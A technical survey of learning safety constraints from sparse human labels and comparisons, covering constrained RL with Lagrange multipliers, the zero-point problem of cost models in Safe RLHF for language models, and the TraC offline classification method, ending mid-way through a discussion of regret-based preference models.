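# Learning safety constraints from sparse labels and human preferences

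## When a safety rule must be learned from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the program may do to earn that reward. For example, a robot should reach its goal without breaking things on the way. Most safe reinforcement learning methods assume that an engineer can write these limits down in advance. For many tasks nobody can, so the program has to learn them from people who watch and judge its behaviour.

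Keeping a car in its lane is one such task. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) notes that a car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. A sensor can measure the time spent outside the lane, so an engineer could penalise each second and cap the total. But a swerve that is fine at low speed with an animal ahead is wrong at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather, and no fixed penalty and cap will fit all of these cases. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that the reward for a self-driving car is easy to define, for instance as travel time. A rule against aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes is harder to write because it has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and even once written, it may take too much computation to apply in a detailed simulator. Tolerance also varies from person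 to person. In an example from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), some people will let a small drone fly past them faster than others will. Even so, someone watching a recording can often tell whether the behaviour was acceptable.

### Cost, threshold and multiplier

Researchers state safe reinforcement learning problems in a common form. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, or run, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish; a segment is a part of a run. Each step earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, a number that measures how unsafe it was to take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The threshold $d$ is the most cost that a run may have on average. Together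 these make up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over runs $\tau$ of the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later steps count a little less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the tasks on which Low and colleagues tested their method, each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and the threshold is 25, so a policy may take an average of roughly 25 steps per run that count as unsafe.

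The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of cost above the threshold. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise $L$ at the current price and changing the price itself:

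$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the threshold is 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A policy with an average cost of 45 pushes the multiplier up by 0.2 in a round, and one with an average cost of 20 lets it fall by 0.05. The floor at zero keeps the price from turning negative, which would pay the policy for being unsafe. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a paper on systems with several agents, lists a condition that theorists commonly attach: some policy must meet the limit with room to spare. If no policy can meet it at all, the multiplier just keeps rising.

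Even when the limit is attainable, the multiplier tends to overshoot. It adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost falls, and it peaks at about the time the cost reaches the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises above the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped these swings by making the multiplier depend on the current excess and its rate of change as well as on the running sum. This did not fully solve the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, describe the 2020 method as highly sensitive to its settings and report that their correction lowers the rate of violations by up to 74%.

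All of this assumes that the program has the threshold and receives the cost at every step. A method that has only human judgements must estimate both or use substitutes for them.

### Labels and comparisons

The judgements come in two forms. A safety label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a state, a segment or a whole run is safe. A comparison is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, or safer, than the other.

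To learn from labels, one can train a cost model, a network that predicts the total cost $\hat C(\tau)$ of a run, together with an estimate $\hat d$ of the threshold. The predicted probability that a person will call the run safe is then

$$P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\sigma\big(\hat d-\hat C(\tau)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half at zero, where the predicted cost equals the threshold. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "safe" and $y$ is 1 for a "safe" label and 0 for an "unsafe" one. Suppose the estimated threshold is 25 and the model predicts a cost of 23 for a run. The probability of "safe" is then $\sigma(25-23)=\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person labels the run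 safe and 2.13 if they label it unsafe. After an unsafe label, training will raise the predicted cost, lower the threshold, or both.

The label does not determine unique values for the cost and the threshold. Low and colleagues, who use this model as a baseline, observe that adding the same constant to both does not change the prediction. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, avoid the ambiguity by fixing the threshold at zero and letting the predicted cost go negative for safe runs.

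For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability of preferring A to B to be the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Where the score is a cost, and less is better, this gives

$$P(\tau_1\text{ is safer than }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),$$

and cross-entropy again serves as the loss. With predicted costs of 3 and 4, the model gives the cheaper run a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, of winning the comparison. The loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if not. Predicted costs of 103 and 104 would give exactly the same figures, which is why comparisons alone cannot fix a threshold.

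The two models are related, because a safety label can be treated as a comparison with an imaginary run whose cost is exactly at the threshold, as Li and colleagues do. But labels don't record how unsafe a run is. A run that scrapes a wall and a run that hits a pedestrian may both be labelled "unsafe", and only a comparison shows which is worse. The answer to a comparison also depends on the question, since a person asked which of two drives is better may pick the faster one, which may well be more dangerous. For this reason Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, collect comparisons about task success and use labels for safety.

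### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers in this area often describe their feedback as sparse, and they use the word for at least three different shortages.

Sparse labelling can mean giving one verdict for a whole run. Some runs in Low and colleagues' experiments last 1,000 steps, and a single "unsafe" at the end does not show which step was unsafe. This makes credit assignment difficult, because harmless steps that often occur in unsafe runs can be mistaken for unsafe ones. Extra verdicts during the run narrow the search. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the first violation occurred somewhere from step 21 to step 40. Chirra and colleagues cut runs into segments for the same purpose, but note that shorter segments mean more work for the person labelling them.

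Sparse can also mean that unsafe examples are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 labelled runs are unsafe, a classifier that always outputs "safe" is right 99% of the time but misses every unsafe run. A common response is to give unsafe examples more weight in the loss. Gong and colleagues fix the ratio between the total weights of safe and unsafe segments. With 900 safe segments, 100 unsafe ones and a ratio of 1, each unsafe segment counts nine times as much as a safe one. Reweighting keeps the safe examples from dominating the loss, but it adds no information about kinds of failure that are missing from the data.

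Finally, there may be few labels of any kind, because human labelling is expensive. The cost model is then subject to ordinary sampling error. A different fifty runs from the same source might have produced a noticeably different model, even if the labels were precise and well balanced.

A project can have one of these shortages without the other. Feldman and colleagues work with about 25 unsafe examples, and they observe that failures may be scarce either because people have labelled little or because the robot seldom fails. Their labels are precise, though, because a person watches a simulation and stops it at the moment the behaviour becomes unsafe, which records the exact state in which each failure happened. More labelling would help them, but slowly if the robot rarely fails. At one failure in 100 runs, somebody has to watch about 2,500 runs to see 25 failures. Finer verdicts would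 hardly help them, but are the obvious thing to try for the 1,000-step runs with one verdict each.

### What a guarantee can be about

Claims that a method is "guaranteed" safe also refer to different properties, and a proof of one may provide very little evidence for another.

The weakest guarantee in practice concerns a classifier's accuracy on new data like its training data. Gong and colleagues bound the difference between the average probability their classifier gives to the correct label on $N$ labelled segments and the same average on new segments from the same source. One part of the bound measures how flexible the classifier is. The other is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, this second part is 0.14 for 100 segments and 0.014 for 10,000. The bound covers only segments from the original source, but a new policy acts differently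 from whatever produced the data and so reaches different states. The bound therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that a policy which looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, stay safe when deployed.

Another kind of guarantee limits the miss rate, the share of unsafe cases that a warning system fails to flag. Feldman and colleagues mark out a region of suspect states that will contain, on average, at least a chosen fraction of the unsafe states that the robot reaches in future. This is useful when accuracy is misleading, as with the classifier above that always outputs "safe", which was 99% accurate but had a miss rate of 100%. The guarantee holds for the same policy under the same starting conditions, and how low a miss rate it can offer depends on the number of recorded failures. It does not limit the false alarm rate, the share of safe cases that the system flags,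 so a system that flags every state would meet it.

The CMDP constrains the average cost of the final policy, so individual runs can still have a much higher cost. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car under the multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues. The mean was 13.72, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 48, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83. Learning the cost adds another source of error, because the constraint then applies to the predicted cost, and the true cost stays within bounds only as far as the prediction is right.

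The most demanding requirement is that no violations occur during training. Stooke and colleagues distinguish the standard problem, where only the final policy has to respect the threshold, from one where every intermediate policy must too. They point out that convergence proofs for the multiplier method assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Even their stricter version limits only an average for each policy, so it would tolerate single accidents. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call zero violations during training a formidable task. One way to avoid violations during training is offline learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and doesn't act until training is over. However, someone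 had to produce the unsafe runs in the recordings, and the program may still be unsafe when it is first used.

### The simulated benchmarks

Three simulators recur in the control experiments. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides tasks in which simulated robots, from a simple point or car to many-jointed walkers, go to goals, push boxes, press buttons, circle an area or run. Depending on the task, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar, knocks a vase, crosses a boundary wall or moves too fast. Bullet Safety Gym is similar but has shorter episodes, and its balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle. MetaDrive simulates driving on easy, medium and hard roads with three densities of traffic.

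For offline learning, Liu and colleagues recorded more than 75,000 runs on 38 tasks from these simulators: 21 from Safety Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet Safety Gym and 9 from MetaDrive. The collection, called DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), came with a common way of scoring policies. Normalised reward places a policy's total reward on a scale between the lowest and highest recorded for the task. Normalised cost is the policy's average total cost divided by the threshold, with a tiny constant added to both to avoid dividing by zero when the threshold is zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. At a threshold of 25, an average cost of 20 gives 0.8, which passes, and 30 gives 1.2, which fails.

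The normalised cost depends on the threshold, which differs between papers. *FAWAC* (2024) uses 10, 20 and 40, while *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. A policy with an average cost of 15 scores 0.375 against a threshold of 40 and 1.5 against a threshold of 10. The 2026 paper also states that the criterion concerns average cost over a run and does not show that the policy was safe in every state. An average over tasks can also hide violations on individual tasks. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) tested a policy that imitates the safe runs in the data. Its mean normalised cost was below 1 in all three simulators, but it still broke the limit on several tasks.

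Each of these tasks comes with a cost function that a programmer wrote. To test a method that learns from judgements, researchers usually hide this function from the method and use it to generate the labels or comparisons that a person would otherwise supply. They can then check the learned constraint against the true one, which is impossible with real human judgements. However, the feedback is perfectly consistent unless they add errors on purpose, and the tests only cover rules that somebody could write down.

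## Safe RLHF and the zero point of a learned cost

No one has written a cost function by hand that measures the harm in a piece of text, so a language model's safety rule has to come from human judgements. The standard way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and a whole response is one run.

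Asking annotators which of two responses is better combines two questions, which is more helpful and which is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) gives the example of a user who wants to know how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other starts to give advice. The advice is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and the refusal is less harmful. Annotators who have to pick one overall winner must decide on their own how to trade helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* asks about the two separately and treats harmlessness as the constraint in a CMDP.

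### What the annotators were asked

Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime and self-harm. They labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They compared harmlessness even when both responses were safe or both were harmful.

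People found this separation hard to understand at first, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed an entrance test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' own answers. Annotation cost about $70,000 in all. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements.

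Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, and trained it in three rounds, naming the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected responses from the latest model, trained new reward and cost models on the judgements, and then trained the language model. From the second round they added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. The table gives the number of response pairs of each kind. Its last column is calculated from these numbers and counts a response once for every pair it appears in.

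| Round | Model that wrote the responses | Both safe | One safe, one harmful | Both harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpaca-7B | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 | 51% |
| 2 | Beaver-v1 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 | 30% |
| 3 | Beaver-v2 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 | 11% |

### Why comparisons cannot say where safe ends

The reward model and the cost model both start as copies of a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. One could try to learn the cost $C(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the same way, from the harmlessness comparisons. Now add any constant $k$ to every cost. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the costs of two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and there the constant cancels,

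$$\big(C(x,y_1)+k\big)-\big(C(x,y_2)+k\big)=C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss. Suppose the two responses have costs of 2 and -1. The model gives a probability of $\sigma(3)$, about 0.95, that an annotator will call the costlier one more harmful. Costs of 7 and 4 give 0.95 as well. But with the threshold at 0, the first pair contains a safe response and the second does not. More comparisons won't help, because the constant cancels in each of them.

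This hardly matters for a reward, since the policy is only trained to increase it. But it matters for a constraint, because every policy meets the limit if $k$ is a large negative number, and none does if $k$ is a large positive number.

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so one could even add a different constant to the costs for each prompt without changing the loss. The least harmful answer to a request for bomb instructions could then have the same cost as the least harmful answer to a request for a cake recipe, even if only the cake recipe is safe. In practice, the network shares its parameters across prompts, which limits these shifts, but the comparisons don't determine the correct constant for each prompt.

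Dai and colleagues tested this by training a cost model on the first round's comparisons alone. The model predicted 69.5% of the held-out comparisons correctly but only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance. Safe and harmful responses had such similar costs that no cutoff could separate them. We would expect this if the zero point varied from prompt to prompt, because a few labels could correct a single misplaced zero.

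In rounds two and three, the researchers added a small regularisation penalty on the square of each cost to stabilise training. Without labels, this penalty would set the constant so that the average cost is zero, but the average response in the data need not lie on the border between safe and unsafe. In the third round, 83% of pairs contained two safe responses, so a zero at the average would probably fall among the safe ones.

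### The label as a comparison with an imaginary response

The safety label supplies the missing information. Imagine, for each prompt, a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful, and set its cost to 0. Calling $y$ harmful then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which under the Bradley–Terry model has the probability

$$P(y\text{ is harmful})=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

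The probability of a "safe" label is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$ or even know what it would look like.

Let $s$ be $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one, so that $\sigma(s\,C)$ is the probability of whichever label the annotator gave. For a pair in which the annotator judged $y_h$ more harmful than $y_l$, the combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

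The comparison term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The two label terms are small when harmful responses have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it. If the costs are again 2 and -1, and the annotator labelled the higher-cost response harmful and the other safe, the comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. With costs of 7 and 4, the comparison term is still 0.05, but the label term for the safe response rises to 4.02 and the total to 4.07.

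This works for a whole dataset too. The loss on every safe label grows without limit as $k$ rises, and the loss on every harmful label does the same as $k$ falls. Each loss is convex in $k$, so if the data contain at least one label of each kind, exactly one value of $k$ minimises the total. In the two-response example it is -0.5, which moves the costs to 1.5 and -1.5. The labels are less informative about a single prompt whose responses are all safe, because they only push its costs down. How far depends on the regularisation and on what the network has learned from other prompts.

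With the label terms included, the first-round cost model correctly predicted 95.62% of safety labels and 74.47% of comparisons, so the labels also improved the ranking. In the two later rounds, label accuracy was about 85%. If the third round's test data had the same mix of labels as the table, a classifier that always answered "safe" would have done better, scoring about 89%.

The two kinds of feedback could conflict. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons between safe responses can push the learned cost of one of them above zero because it is worse than the others. They point out that $n$ responses give $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons but only $n$ labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. However, the loss above includes both responses' labels in every pair, so the ten comparisons come with twenty label terms.

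The gradients of the loss also count against their conclusion. Suppose the worst of several safe responses has a cost of 1 and the others have lower costs. When it is paired with one of the others, the comparison pushes its cost up with a strength below 0.5, while its safe label pushes the cost down with a strength of $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Training therefore lowers the cost until it is zero or below. A safe response can still end up with a cost above zero if annotators contradict themselves, for instance by ranking it as more harmful than a response they labelled harmful, or if the network cannot fit all the examples.

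Pandit and colleagues found such errors in the Safe RLHF cost model. It gave a score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal to help with breaking into government databases. Both scores are on the unsafe side of zero. They attribute the errors to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which seem to raise the cost regardless of context. Their own cost model, a classifier trained only on labels, agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time on a test set they assembled.

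Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier to supply the cost, but it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model. This may be because labels give little guidance on which of two harmful responses is worse, and a policy that still produces mostly harmful responses needs that guidance to improve. Human evaluators preferred the newer method by Pandit and colleagues in about 60% of comparisons, but that method changed the penalty as well as the cost model, so this figure doesn't show which cost model is better.

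### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they used the usual CMDP limit on the average cost instead, taken over prompts and the policy's responses. The threshold $b$ was 0 in the first round and -3 in the other two, which left a margin. A further penalty kept the policy close to a reference policy, the model from the start of the round. The Lagrange multiplier followed a variant of the usual update,

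$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\bar C-b\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is a running average of recent costs. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive without a floor at zero.

The researchers compared this with subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, trying seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. With a fixed multiple, the zero point has no effect, because adding a constant to every cost changes every response's score equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. The adjustable multiplier depends on the zero point because it responds to whether the average cost is above or below the threshold.

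On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's after the third round. The paper plots the rates for Beaver-v1 and v2 but doesn't give the numbers. The last column of the table above gives rough estimates of 30% and 11%, although those responses came from a different and changing set of prompts. The improvement is large, but Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve on, and the team wrote many of the prompts and used its own annotators as judges.

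Human evaluators also compared the models directly. Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Elo ratings are a form of Bradley–Terry score, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The researchers had to choose a starting value and set Alpaca-7B to 1000. That number is not based on any safety label, so a harmlessness rating of 1238 does not show whether a model is safe.

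### What the label does not fix

The label determines whether a response's cost should be above or below zero, but not the scale of the costs. If annotators always agree, stretching the scale always lowers the loss. Doubling the costs in the earlier example from 2 and -1 to 4 and -2 reduces the loss from 0.49 to 0.15. Regularisation and the length of training determine how far the scale stretches. Stretching is harmless with a threshold of 0, because an average cost below zero stays below zero. With a threshold of -3, however, the same policy may fail on a compressed scale and pass on a stretched one.

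The scale also doesn't measure how severe harms are across prompts. The labels don't record severity, and the annotators compared only responses to the same prompt, so the data contain no direct evidence that bomb-making instructions are worse than a mild insult.

When annotators disagree, a cost of zero means that half of them call the response harmful. Suppose many people label one response and 40% call it harmful. The cost that best fits these labels is $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about -0.41, so the response counts as safe. If 10% call it harmful, the best-fitting cost is about -2.2, and a developer who wanted to rule out such responses would have to limit the cost of each response to a value below -2.2. A response that nearly everyone considers slightly harmful can therefore get a higher cost than one that 60% of people consider catastrophic, which gets only about 0.41.

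Constraining the average cost creates a further problem, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of -10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is -2.5, so the policy meets a threshold of 0 even though half of its responses are harmful. A margin of 3 doesn't rule this out, because costs of -10 and 4 average -3. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

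They fix this by replacing each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging. Costs of -10 and 5 then become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the safe response can no longer offset the harmful one. In training, safe responses affect only the reward part of the update, while unsafe ones also incur the penalty. This reduced the number of unsafe responses in the experiment where the average constraint had failed. But the method depends even more on an accurate zero. A harmless response that the cost model wrongly places above zero will keep adding to the penalty, and because the new average can never be negative, a multiplier that follows it will not fall.

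Pandit and colleagues address part of the problem with a classifier whose cost is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that a response is harmful. The average cost is then the predicted share of harmful responses, and no single safe response can offset many harmful ones. They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the threshold. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the best policy's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most a chosen amount. In their experiments, they used a moderate penalty without calculating the size the theorem requires. The theorem also bounds only the classifier's average output, so it does not cover the classifier's mistakes or limit the cost of individual responses.

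### What later methods kept

Most successors have kept the separate treatment of helpfulness and harm, but changed how the policy learns from it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Other methods drop the cost model. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, keeps the yes-or-no labels and trains the language model directly on comparisons. When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, it reverses the preference. It needs no zero point because it has no learned cost. A reversal is only possible in pairs with one safe and one harmful response, which made up 15% of Dai and colleagues' first-round data and 11% of their third-round data.

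*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the cost model from Safe RLHF and adds a statistical test before release, but drops the label terms from the loss. Its cost model is therefore trained on comparisons alone, which don't determine the zero point. For long control tasks, Gong and colleagues instead drop the cost comparisons and keep the labels.

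Two papers from 2026 also address the training procedure, which Dai and colleagues had supported only with experiments. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms of this type converge. The algorithms do not fit a reward model, and they handle conversations of any length. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

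*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training. Some recent algorithms learn by making small random changes to the policy and asking people to judge the results, so people see responses from many policies that nobody intends to release. The paper gives a method that, with high probability, keeps all of these trial policies and every intermediate version of the main policy within the harmlessness constraints.

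## TraC, a policy trained as a classifier of desirable behaviour

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and adjusts a multiplier to balance reward against cost. TraC (Contrastive Trajectory Classification), which Gong and colleagues released in December 2024, uses no reward model, cost model or multiplier. It is an offline method that sorts recorded runs into desirable and undesirable ones, then trains the policy so that its own action probabilities distinguish the two groups.

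In the experiments, the labels came from recorded costs and rewards rather than from people. But the loss is nearly the same as some losses developers use to train language models on human judgements, so in principle people could supply the labels.

### Sorting and weighting the runs

Gong and colleagues first compare each run's total cost with the threshold. They treat runs above it as unsafe and put all of them into the undesirable set. They then rank the safe runs by total reward, put the top $x$% into the desirable set and the bottom $y$% into the undesirable set, and discard any in between.

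The percentages differ between simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, the better half of the safe runs is desirable, and the worse half is undesirable, along with the unsafe runs. The desirable runs are the better half of the safe runs in Bullet Safety Gym and the best quarter in MetaDrive. In both of these simulators $y$ is zero, so only unsafe runs are undesirable.

Each run also has a weight that depends on its total reward $v$. For a desirable run it is

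$$w=\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}},$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards in the data. With $\delta=0.7$, the value in the main experiments, the weight is 1 for the best run and 0.85 for one halfway up the scale. For safe runs in the undesirable set the order is reversed, so the worst performers weigh most. Every unsafe run has a weight of 1, however unsafe it was. At a threshold of 40, a run with a cost of 41 counts as much as one with a cost of 200, while a fast run with a cost of 39 is an example to imitate.

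A second pair of weights, $\lambda_d$ for desirable runs and $\lambda_u$ for undesirable ones, corrects for unequal numbers. If there are $N_d$ and $N_u$ runs of each kind, the weights satisfy

$$\lambda_d+\lambda_u=1,\qquad \frac{\lambda_d N_d}{\lambda_u N_u}=\eta .$$

Suppose there are 500 desirable runs and 50 undesirable ones, and $\eta$ is 0.25. Then $\lambda_d/\lambda_u=0.25\times 50/500=1/40$, so each undesirable run counts 40 times as much as a desirable one, before weighting by return (total reward). A factor of 10 corrects for the smaller number of undesirable runs, and a factor of 4 gives priority to avoiding them.

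This formula may be wrong. Gong and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 0.25 to 2 on three tasks and found that reward tended to fall as $\eta$ rose, such as from 0.21 to 0.14 on a task where a car pushes a box. They explain that a higher $\eta$ reduces the weight on desirable runs, but in their formula it increases that weight. If the explanation is right and the formula is inverted, each undesirable run in the example counts only 2.5 times as much as a desirable one.

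### The policy's own score

Before using the two sets, Gong and colleagues train a policy to imitate all the recorded runs, safe and unsafe alike. This is called behaviour cloning. A frozen copy becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training continues from there. The desirability score of a run $\tau$ is

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

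Each term is positive if the new policy makes the recorded action more probable than the reference does, and negative if it makes the action less probable. The temperature $\alpha$, 0.1 or 0.2 in the experiments, scales each term.

The sigmoid of the score is the predicted probability that the run is desirable. With $y=1$ for desirable runs and $y=0$ for undesirable ones, the loss is the average over runs of

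$$-\,\lambda_d\,w\,y\,\log\sigma\big(\psi(\tau)\big)\;-\;\lambda_u\,w\,(1-y)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau))\big).$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with weights. Unusually, the classifier has no parameters of its own, so the only way to classify a run as desirable is to make the policy more likely to take the actions in that run.

This example uses $\alpha=0.2$, no discounting, and two runs of two steps each. In the first run, the new policy makes the recorded actions 2 and 1.5 times as probable as the reference does. The score is $0.2\,(\ln 2+\ln 1.5)=0.22$, which gives a probability of 0.55. In the second run, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.8, the score is -0.18, and the probability is 0.45. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every run has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

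For continuous actions such as steering angles, the network outputs a single action, and Gong and colleagues set the log-probability of the recorded action to minus the squared distance between the two. If the reference policy's action is 0.5 away from the recorded action and the new policy's is 0.3 away, the log ratio for that step is $0.25-0.09=0.16$. Training therefore moves the policy's actions closer to those in desirable runs and further from those in undesirable ones.

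Without the sigmoid, training would raise the log-probability of desirable runs and lower that of undesirable ones. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the policy could keep improving its objective forever by making unsafe actions ever less probable, and training would become unstable. In TraC, the push away from an undesirable run is proportional to $\sigma(\psi)$, which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and only 0.02 at a score of -4, so a run that the policy already avoids has almost no further effect.

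Apart from the discount, training weights every step of a run equally. If a car hits a wall at step 80, training also makes the 79 earlier actions less probable. Desirable runs that contain the same harmless actions can offset this, because the increases and decreases in probability partly cancel, leaving mainly the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour. This requires safe and unsafe runs that pass through similar states.

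Two training choices make it harder to identify which steps made a run undesirable. For long runs, Gong and colleagues train on segments, which are three quarters of a run in Safety Gymnasium and a quarter in MetaDrive. A quarter of an unsafe drive counts as undesirable even if it contains no violation. They also use a discount factor of 0.99 in Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym. An action 100 steps into a segment then counts 37% as much as the first, and one 500 steps in counts less than 1%, so the actions that lead to a late accident receive almost no correction.

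### Regret and the link to human preferences

The log ratio in the score comes from research on how people compare behaviour. Most preference learning assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

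They propose that people judge segments by regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity if the program first takes action $a$. The advantage $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, and the probability of preferring one segment to another is the sigmoid of the second segment's regret minus the first's. The car that is about to crash has high regret because it could have braked or turned.

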